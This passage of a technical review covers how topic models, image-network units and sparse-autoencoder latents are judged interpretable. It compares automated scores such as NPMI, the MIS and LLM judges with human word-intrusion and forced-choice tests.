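The largest disagreements come from how NPMI treats rare words. On Wikipedia, LDA's highest-scoring topics included "station line bridge railway trains" at 0.274, while D-VAE's included "spore basidia spores mycologist hyphae" at 0.456. The topics below, all from the 2021 study, show how the scores differ from people's judgments.

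| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterline, conning, turrets, boilers, amidships | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| shareholders, earnings, takeover, shares | 0.18 | 3.00 | 81% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Everyone found the intruder among the words about local government, yet the topic has one of the lowest automated coherence scores. "Mayor" and "county" are related, but most passages that contain one don't contain the other within ten words.

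Workers reported knowing the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. They were less likely to know the words in topics with higher coherence scores (a correlation of −0.29). When Hoyle and colleagues removed answers from workers who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved on both tasks.

So the metric was not always wrong when it disagreed with people. A mycologist, for example, would have no trouble with the fungus topic. But unfamiliar words explain only part of the disagreement, because the metrics still exaggerated the differences between models after this filtering. Prouteau and colleagues also avoided the problem by choosing annotators who knew the field. They gave 330 questions on word intrusion to philosophy students trained in the philosophy of science, using topics from 16,917 articles in that field. The word intrusion results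 and C<sub>v</sub> still did not always agree.

### Whether experts can use the topics

Social scientists who use topic models label each topic after reading its words and documents, so Doogan and Buntine had experts do the same. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a newer model for short texts that uses word vectors, to 123,629 tweets about Australian politics. Four experts each saw 780 word lists and either wrote a label for each or answered "NA".

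None of the coherence scores tested correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how closely the experts' labels agreed. The experts could not label the topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", although it had the ninth-highest NPMI coherence score of sixty topics. The words fit together, since half are colours, but they don't name anything that people were discussing.

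Two of the experts then read thirty tweets from each of 120 topics. One topic looked like "Gun control" from its words, which included "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control", but its tweets were about an act on foreign interference. Neither a score computed from the word list nor a person who sees only that list can detect this error. Some evidence did support coherence scores. Among the top quarter of LDA's topics, NPMI with counts from Australian news correlated strongly (0.825) with how well the words matched the tweets. But that is a small group of topics, and the result did not hold for MetaLDA.

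Researchers following accepted practice could also pick different winners, depending on details that papers often omit. LDA was significantly better when Doogan and Buntine averaged NPMI over all topics, but MetaLDA was significantly better when they averaged over only the best 20% or 50%. NPMI was highest for models with 60 topics when the counts came from Wikipedia, but for models with 10 topics when they came from Australian news. Doogan and Buntine compare coherence scores to BLEU, the translation score that inspired automated topic evaluation, and argue that both are too crude for a complete evaluation.

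### From validated score to target

The early studies were right that NPMI tracked people's judgements of the topics researchers had at the time. Its later problems come from two changes in how researchers used it.

One reason for the disagreement was the move to models that produce different kinds of topics. Among classical topics, a low score often meant a jumble of words, so a higher score usually meant a better topic. In the 2021 study, most topics from every model made sense to people. When few topics are jumbles, the remaining differences in NPMI probably depend more on how specialised the words are, and people don't consider more specialised words an improvement.

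Researchers also began using the scores to select models. Suppose a score correlates at 0.4 with human judgement across 164 candidate models, both are normally distributed, and a researcher keeps the candidate with the highest score. On average, that model will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the score but only 0.4 × 2.7 ≈ 1.1 above it in human judgement. The score therefore makes the chosen model look much better than it is, even if the relationship between score and judgement stays the same. That relationship may also weaken. If the search can reach models that raise the score in some other way, such as by favouring rare words, it will tend to find them.

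Hoyle and colleagues raise a possible explanation in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of selecting for high NPMI from the effect of the new models, because they chose all three models, including LDA, that way.

### Language models as raters

Instead of counting words, researchers can ask a language model the questions that people used to answer. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT both tasks from the 2021 study, on the same 300 topics. The table shows rank correlations with the human scores, and its last column shows how well groups of people agreed with each other.

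| Task | NPMI | C<sub>v</sub> | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Word intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT came close to the human level on ratings, although the two formulas it was compared with used their best reference corpus. It was no better than counting words on word intrusion. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as people's (72.2% against 71.2%), but it succeeded and failed on different topics. Matching people's average accuracy therefore doesn't show that an automated judge can replace people.

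Stammbach and colleagues also asked whether better ratings lead to a better choice of model. They fitted LDA with 20 to 400 topics to two collections whose documents already had human-assigned categories. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists did not track how well the topics matched those categories. They then had ChatGPT label each topic's ten most probable documents, and how often those labels agreed did track the match. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, choosing by the word ratings gave 100 topics, while choosing by either the document labels or the human categories gave 20. This supports Doogan and Buntine's case for reading the documents, though Stammbach and colleagues had used the same bills to choose their prompt.

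Researchers have since begun to use language model ratings much as they used NPMI. *S2WTM* (2025) introduced a neural topic model and ranked it above its competitors on GPT-4's ratings of 20 topics, which averaged 2.7 out of 3. The 2023 validation covered a different language model and three other topic models. In a user study, *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) found that a GPT model's ratings did not reflect differences that were clear to people. The model gave a topic on parsing 2.8 or 3 out of 3, although users judged that topic relatively poor.

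The choice between old and new scores can reverse a ranking. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared them across 90 models on each of three corpora. The correlation between NPMI and language model ratings was 0.55 on one corpus, 0.23 on another and −0.34 on the third, where models with higher NPMI tended to get worse ratings. UMass, which had agreed poorly with human judgments in 2021, correlated with the ratings at 0.57 to 0.65 on all three. These correlations are between automated scores, so they can't show which score is right. NPMI remains in use, and *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) reports it alongside language model ratings.

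*Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topics from the latents of sparse autoencoders, points out that NPMI also cannot compare topic models with different vocabularies. It instead shows a language model a document and the topics that two topic models assigned to it, and asks which set describes the document better.

### PROXANN

Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test around what users of topic models do, which is to work out a category from some documents and then apply it to others. For each topic, an annotator goes through three steps:

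1. Read seven documents and fifteen keywords from the topic, and write a label for the category.
2. Read seven further documents, chosen to range from high to low in their share of the topic, and score how well each fits the category from 1 to 5.
3. Rank those seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The topic gets a high score if the annotator's answers put the documents in the same order as the topic model. A topic whose words are related but whose documents are not, like the "Gun control" example, should get a low score. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of document pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

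The study covered Wikipedia articles and summaries of congressional bills, with at least four annotators per topic. It compared LDA with a neural topic model and with BERTopic, which groups documents by their embeddings, then picks words for each group. Annotators judged eight topics per model and collection, or 48 in all. LDA, the oldest method, did best on Wikipedia, and BERTopic did worst. As a check on the instructions, annotators also did the task on documents grouped by Wikipedia's own categories. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.80 on fit and 0.86 on ranking. For the models' topics, agreement on fit was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia and 0.31 to 0.37 on the bills.

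A language model can follow the same steps, except that it ranks documents by comparing two at a time. To test whether it can replace a person, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues leave out one annotator and check whether the model's answers or that annotator's are closer to those of the remaining annotators. On individual documents, GPT-4o mini's answers were at least as close as the omitted annotator's 56–71% of the time, depending on the task and collection. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the range was 22–53%. The researchers conclude from these comparisons that the best language models are statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator.

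That conclusion depends on a lenient test. The test gives the language model a margin of 0.1, so a model can pass while doing slightly worse than a person. Each person judged only seven documents, so the study combined different people's answers into artificial annotators. Matching one annotator is also a modest achievement when annotators disagree. The next table shows how closely each method's ranking of topics matches the ranking from human answers. The last row compares one person with the others.

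| | Fit, Wikipedia | Fit, bills | Ranking, Wikipedia | Ranking, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI shows no relationship with the human rankings, but each column covers only 24 topics, so a weak one could have gone undetected. The result is also less surprising because NPMI measures the word list, while this test measures the documents. The language models do better, and on the bills they match the group more closely than a single person does. But a τ of 0.31 means two topics come out in the right order only about 65% of the time. All the language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

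In the human data, low agreement between annotators often meant that a topic was too broad or mixed several themes. A stand-in for one annotator cannot show this disagreement, so detecting such topics requires several people's answers or a language model that can predict where people would disagree.

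## Human tests of units in image networks

Researchers test whether a unit in an image network makes sense to people by showing them images that activate it. A unit is a neuron or, in a convolutional neural network (CNN), a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in an image. Averaging a channel's output over all positions gives one activation per image.

### The two-alternative forced choice

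Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the test that later studies adapted. It is a two-alternative forced choice, a format from the experimental study of perception. For each unit, a question takes three steps:

1. Run a large set of photographs through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate the unit.
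2. Show the participant nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and, separately, nine that activate it weakly.
3. Show two new photographs, called queries, one from each end of the ranking, and ask which one also activates the unit strongly.

Participants learn about the unit only from the reference images. They don't see its activations, and nobody tells them what it is supposed to detect. One of the two queries is correct, so someone who guesses is right half the time. If a participant recognizes the pattern in a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 80% would then mean the participant recognized the pattern in only 60% of the questions.

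Like word intrusion, this task tests recognition, and participants don't have to give a description. But the chance level is 50% rather than 17%, so guessing produces high scores more often. Someone who guesses on 30 questions gets 20 or more right about 5% of the time.

### Photographs against feature visualizations

In 2020, many researchers studied units through feature visualizations, which are synthetic images computed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. An algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. This alone produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking structure. Supporters hoped that these images would isolate what a unit responds to, whereas photographs also contain whatever tends to appear alongside it.

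Borowski and colleagues tested this on Inception V1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In the first experiment, ten participants chose the right query 82% of the time when the references were feature visualizations. With photographs as references, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, accuracy rose to 92%, and correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without references, accuracy was close to 50%.

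A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, with 91% for photographs and 72% for visualizations. With only one strongly activating reference instead of the full set, the figures were 73% and 64%. Experts on CNNs did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones. The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed small differences in either comparison.

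### Covering part of an image

Choosing between two whole photographs is a coarse test. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes and one that responds to dogs' faces would have nearly the same top photographs, so people could answer correctly for both without knowing which feature each unit responds to. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore asked people to predict the effect of an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a square patch in each. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

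The researchers tested units from nine layers of Inception V1 in more than 12,000 trials with 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and two experts. The table compares the workers' accuracy with that in the first experiment of 2020.

| References | Choosing between photographs (2020) | Choosing between covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | near 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 67% |
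| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

References of any kind raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points, and feature visualizations had no clear advantage. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because the two experts, who had designed the task, did just 1–6% better than the workers.

The first row also shows that 50%, the score expected from random guessing, is too low a baseline for this task. People without references knew nothing about the unit but still got 60% right, presumably by using what they know about photographs and assuming that a network responds to the conspicuous parts. A simple rule that always chose the copy with the main object less covered got 63%.

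### Larger networks and harder questions

Larger networks might have clearer units, because a network with more units has less need for superposition. Training on more data might also help, because it makes a network's decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the original forced-choice task. Its nine models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and from about one million to 400 million training images. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks. About thirty people judged each unit.

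For every model, accuracy was about 80% with photographs as references, and photographs again helped more than feature visualizations. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. These results are strong evidence against a large benefit from scale within the tested range, but the study didn't include vision models with billions of parameters, which already existed. It also tested only single units, not other directions in activation space.

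Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder for two of the models by taking queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations instead of the very ends of the ranking. The references stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others. With feature visualizations, accuracy there was close to chance. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, so the harder queries did not seem to belong to a separate kind of behaviour.

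Extreme queries are easy because participants need only a rough idea of what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to the ears of spaniels. Its top photographs all show spaniels, and the opposite query might be a bridge. A participant who thinks the unit detects animals, dogs or brown fur will choose correctly, as will one who has noticed the ears. Researchers can therefore use the easy task to identify units that people cannot interpret, but not to determine which of two good units people understand better. Units that did well in the easy version did not necessarily do better than others in the harder ones.

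### When a visualization misleads

Feature visualizations can also fail for a reason that no participant could notice. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations had nothing to do with how they processed photographs. One method adds a classifier that checks whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The two are easy to tell apart because visualizations start as noise, and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. The altered unit copies a unit that responds to feathers if the input is a photograph, and one that responds to donuts if it is synthetic. A researcher who visualizes the altered unit therefore sees a donut instead of the feathers it responds to in photographs.

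Altering the whole last layer of Inception V1 in this way reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualization without changing that network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception V1, since few networks will have been sabotaged. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as cats. If a visualization of the cat unit shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. In the first two thirds of the network, its activations were about as similar to those from cat photographs as those from photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This may help explain why photographs were the better references in the human tests.

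Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The third part of the paper proves that, for neural networks in general, this information cannot guarantee a correct answer even to whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Visualizations can still help in practice, as the 82% accuracy in 2020 shows, but that success depends on how the particular network behaves. The photographs that activate a unit most also don't establish how it responds to other images, which is consistent with the fall in accuracy on less extreme queries.

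### Replacing people with image similarity

At the rate of the 2023 study, testing every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore looked for a formula to replace the human tests, as topic modellers had.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of the five images that most strongly activate a unit. It works like NPMI coherence, with images in place of words. LPIPS measures the similarity by comparing another image network's responses to the two images.

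To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues used it to answer the forced-choice questions from the 2023 study. Their program chose whichever query was most similar to any of the strong references. They measured its agreement with the human choices by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC reached 0.71 in early layers of one network and was lower in later layers. This is modest evidence, and it supports the index only indirectly, because the index uses LPIPS in a different calculation. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index to the program's accuracy because the accuracy was often at its ceiling, a problem that easy questions also cause with people.

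In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the machine interpretability score (MIS), which simulates the whole task. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to human judgements of which images look alike. Let *q*⁺ and *q*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating queries, *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ the two sets of references, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity between a query and a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

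$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,]\big)$$

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values near 1. The constant α scales the result to the range of human scores. The MIS is the average of *p* over 20 questions about the unit.

Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while the weak query has similarities of 0.2 and 0.4. The expression in square brackets is then (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.2 − 0.4) = 0.5, so *p* is above one half.

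Zimmermann and colleagues fitted α on 5% of the units from the 2023 study. The correlation between the MIS and human accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. The second figure is close to the maximum, because the noise from having only thirty answers per unit would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. To test the MIS's predictions, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in each of two networks, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, and the correlation was 0.85.

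The MIS has much better human validation than coherence scores had. It matched human results for single units more closely than NPMI did for single topics in a 2014 validation of NPMI, and it also passed a test on units chosen for their extreme scores. But like NPMI, it was soon applied to cases that people hadn't checked. The 2024 study used it to score more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (a correlation of about −0.5). The study also scored sparse autoencoder latents and found that they were not systematically more interpretable than the original units, although the human data covered only ordinary units.

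An untrained network also scored above chance, because many of its units depended on colour and so their top images looked alike. The paper opens by noting that researchers can optimize whatever they can measure at scale, and it suggests training networks to score well on the MIS. The MIS would then be an optimization target, like NPMI, and a network could raise its score by having more units that respond to plain colours.

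### Right answers by elimination

Rearranging the expression in square brackets reveals a second way to answer correctly:

$$[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\,] + [\,s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\,]$$

In the example, this is 0.4 + 0.1. The first part measures how much better the strong query matches the strong references, which are meant to show what the unit responds to. The second part measures how much better the weak query matches the weak references. If the strong references are useless, the first part is about zero, but the second can still raise *p* above one half.

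People can also choose the right query by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weak references include pictures of corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the answer. The 2020 study contained early hints of this. Three participants said that the weak references had been important to their decisions, and Borowski and colleagues wrote that they were often surprised when people found the correct image.

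Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this shortcut matters. They repeated the task for two models from the 2023 study, but replaced the strong references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. Participants should have had little to go on, yet they got 60.0% right for the CNN ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. (A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.)

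The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26. However, ResNet-50's higher baseline also left it less room to improve, and both models cover about 57% of the distance from baseline to 100%. The control shows that the forced-choice test cannot determine which model is more interpretable when their accuracies differ by only a few points, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable one.

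### Testing directions instead of single units

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026), by the same group, had already raised the problem of elimination. It mainly tested whether people understand learned directions better than single neurons. The study used 80 neurons from each of two CNNs, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on them. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which, like a sparse autoencoder, describes activations as combinations of learned directions. They then tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

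Across three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses, including a control for the elimination shortcut, people did consistently better with dictionary elements than with neurons. The gap was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when people judged dictionary elements, apparently because ResNet50 has more superposition and its individual neurons reveal less about its features. Comparisons of models by their neurons, such as the 2023 comparison, may therefore partly measure how well features align with neurons.

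These results seem to conflict with the MIS results, which showed no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoders. The two studies used different dictionary methods, so the difference could come from the dictionaries or from the score. Deciding between these explanations would require human judgments and MIS scores for the same latents.

### Pointing and describing

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each photograph. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The other group described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. These tasks cover two of the four claims set out at the start, because a click is a prediction about a new image and a written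 answer is a description.

The click score measures how active the feature is at the chosen spot relative to the rest of the image. It runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the spot has average activity. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were, and a separate image-text model measured how well each description matched the feature's top images.

The study covered about 6,000 sparse autoencoder latents from six vision transformers. Its results come from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. Two of the models were trained on labelled images. The other four were general-purpose foundation models, trained on images alone or on images with text.

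| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower on clicks and agreement than ViT-B, a model of comparable size trained on labelled images. DINOv2's features had the lowest scores on both measures, yet people were most confident about them, so asking people whether they understand a feature is evidently a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

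The comparison may favour the models trained on labels. Colin and colleagues chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs, and models that learn from labels are likely to develop features that match nameable categories. The click test may also have a baseline problem, because someone who ignored the references and clicked on the main object would probably score above 50, for the same reason that people without references got 60% right in 2021.

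Models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a similar pattern among single units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship. The new correlation comes from only six models, so it could reflect some other difference between them. The tasks also differ, since people can choose between two whole photographs without knowing where a feature is active.

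## Intruder detection for sparse autoencoder latents

In the image tests, people compared pictures without having to describe what they saw. Paulo and Belrose wanted a similar test for the latents of language models, so they adapted word intrusion, using passages of text instead of single words. A judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out.

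### Why leave out the explanation

In most evaluations of SAE latents, one language model writes an explanation from activating examples, and another uses that explanation to predict activations on new text. A low score can mean that the latent follows no clear pattern, or that the first model described the pattern badly. The quality of the description depends on choices such as how many examples the first model sees, how strongly they activate the latent, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Paulo and Belrose wanted a score that depends on the latent and not on these choices.

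They also question the assumption that an interpretable latent's meaning must fit into a short phrase. They consider a latent interpretable if its pattern can be recognized, even if nobody can describe it.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) later found that explanation-based scores for individual latents changed when a different language model wrote the explanations. Three of the four scores tested changed even more when the researchers drew a new random set of activating examples. Intruder detection avoids the first source of variation because it uses no explanation, but it still depends on a random draw of examples.

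### Building a question

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, of which 32 could be active at a time. For each latent, a question takes five steps:

1. Collect 32-token passages that activate the latent, and divide them into activation deciles, from the strongest tenth to the weakest.
2. Pick one decile at random and take four passages from it.
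3. Add an intruder, which is a passage that activates other latents but not this one.
4. Highlight the tokens that activate the latent. In the intruder, highlight randomly chosen tokens, about as many as in an average activating passage.
5. Shuffle the five passages and ask which one does not belong.

For a latent that responds to units of measurement, the activating passages might include "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", with a passage about walking a dog as the intruder. A judge who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the deciles.

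Taking all four passages from one decile allows separate tests of weak activations. If strong and weak examples were mixed, the strong ones could reveal the pattern, and the judge might answer correctly even if the weak ones had nothing in common.

### How people and language models did

Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves. They shuffled the latents so that they would rarely see the same one several times in a row, and they did not know which decile a question came from. In the first version, from July 2025, they judged 56 latents and found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the top decile. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They extended the test to 105 latents for the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, and the average was 64%.

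The score of any single latent is much less certain, because people answered only 10 to 20 questions about each one. If a judge gets 8 out of 10 right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into five grades of interpretability, each 20 points wide, so this latent could belong to any of the top three. A person who guesses on all ten questions also has about a one in three chance of scoring 30% or more.

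The main language model judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, answered 50 questions per latent. Its scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.85 in the first version and 0.83 in the second. This may be close to the maximum, because if the true scores of latents have a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise from 15 human answers per latent would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.9. Claude's scores were mostly lower than the human ones. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that the model did not succeed by finding patterns too convoluted for people to see. The judge has to be a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores agreed less well with the human scores.

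These correlations are higher than those for coherence scores, but the human evidence comes from only two judges, who had designed the test and knew what SAE latents tend to look like. On 40 latents with three to five questions each, their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one judge and 0.69 with the other. Experts had little advantage over lay people in the image experiments, so outsiders might have done about as well, but the study didn't test any. It tested larger models, such as Gemma 2 9B, only with automated judges.

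### Intruders from another decile

Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, though still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the weak deciles. For these latents at least, weak activations seem to carry information.

A variant of the test asks whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. All five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile than the other four. Paulo and Belrose worked out what two simple kinds of latent would produce:

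- If a latent stands for one thing that is either present or absent, passages from different deciles should look alike, and accuracy should be near 20%.
- If a latent stands for one thing that comes in degrees, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. A strong intruder among weak passages should be as easy to find as a weak one among strong passages.

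The results fit neither. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy reached 51% when four passages came from the top decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the four passages came from a low decile, accuracy was rarely above chance, and it fell to around 13% when the intruder came from a high decile.

Accuracy below chance means the judge systematically chose a wrong passage, as people did with "taxis" in the word intrusion test. One plausible explanation is that weakly activating passages are more varied. Four strong passages establish a pattern, so a weak one stands out. Among four weak passages, the strong one may look the most typical, so the judge picks one of the others.

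Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be both all-or-nothing and limited to a single meaning. But the test can't distinguish a change in meaning from a change in wording. If a latent's strongest activations all fall on "kilograms" and its weaker ones on various other units, a judge could tell the deciles apart even though every passage contains a unit of measurement.

### Example embedding scoring

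Intruder detection needs a strong language model to answer many questions about every latent. Paulo and Belrose therefore also tried example embedding scoring, which takes less compute because it needs only an embedding model, a small network that turns a passage into a vector. If a latent follows a pattern, the vectors for its activating examples should lie close together.

The method takes *N* activating examples with embeddings *e*<sub>i</sub>⁺ and *N* non-activating ones with embeddings *e*<sub>i</sub>⁻. It then takes one new passage of each kind, the queries *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, and measures how much closer each query is to its own group than to the other:

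$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right]$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\cos(q^-, e_i^-) - \cos(q^-, e_i^+)\right]$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the activating examples and 0.3 to the others, a difference of 0.2. If *q*⁻ has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.25, it is also closer to the activating group, but only by 0.1, so Δ₋ is −0.1. The method still ranks this pair correctly because the difference is larger for *q*⁺. The latent's score is the AUROC, the share of such comparisons that are correct, where 0.5 is chance.

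The sum Δ₊ + Δ₋ has the same form as the expression in square brackets in the machine interpretability score for image networks. Answering by elimination should be less of a problem here than with that score, because the non-activating passages are selected at random.

Scores from an off-the-shelf embedding model with 22 million parameters had a correlation of 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for the language model judge. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model doesn't interpret the highlighting correctly, so it represents the whole passage and gives little weight to the tokens that activate the latent. A latent that activates on the word "but" in texts of every kind would score near 0.5, although a reader would easily see the pattern.

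In the 2026 version, Paulo and Belrose trained a larger embedding model on examples from about 300 latents of another network. Its correlation with people was 0.78, compared with 0.42 for an untrained embedding model and 0.75 for the language model judge on the same latents. The embedding method, which takes less compute than the judge, may therefore be good enough for scoring large dictionaries. But it is no longer fully independent of explanations, because the 300 training latents had scored well on two explanation-based tests, fuzzing and detection. The embedding model may have learned to find patterns that are easy to describe.

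Example embedding scoring, like the coherence scores used for topics, replaces the judge with a measure of how similar a unit's top items are. Its results depend on the embedding model, just as coherence scores depend on the reference corpus. The untrained version's correlation of 0.48 is about the same as the best that NPMI achieved on single topics in 2021.

A coherence score can agree closely with intruder detection when ranking whole methods. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, compared four ways of extracting concepts for text classifiers on seven datasets. They computed C<sub>v</sub> from each concept's ten most activated words, and also asked people to find the intruder among four passages. C<sub>v</sub> and the human test ranked the four methods in almost the same order on every dataset. The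 only reversal was on hotel reviews, where the method with slightly higher coherence (0.49 against 0.48) had lower intruder accuracy (67% against 77%). These scores are averages over many concepts, and averaging also made NPMI look better in the early topic studies. They don't show that C<sub>v</sub> could pick out the good concepts within one method.

### The same test on a protein model

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used intruder detection on a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Residues serve as tokens, and because there are only twenty common kinds, it is much easier to check what a judge is responding to.

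The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received five windows of 33 residues each, along with the protein's name and notes on known sites nearby. It answered 5,640 questions about 141 latents. Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as interpretable if the judge found the intruder at least half the time, and 17 latents passed.

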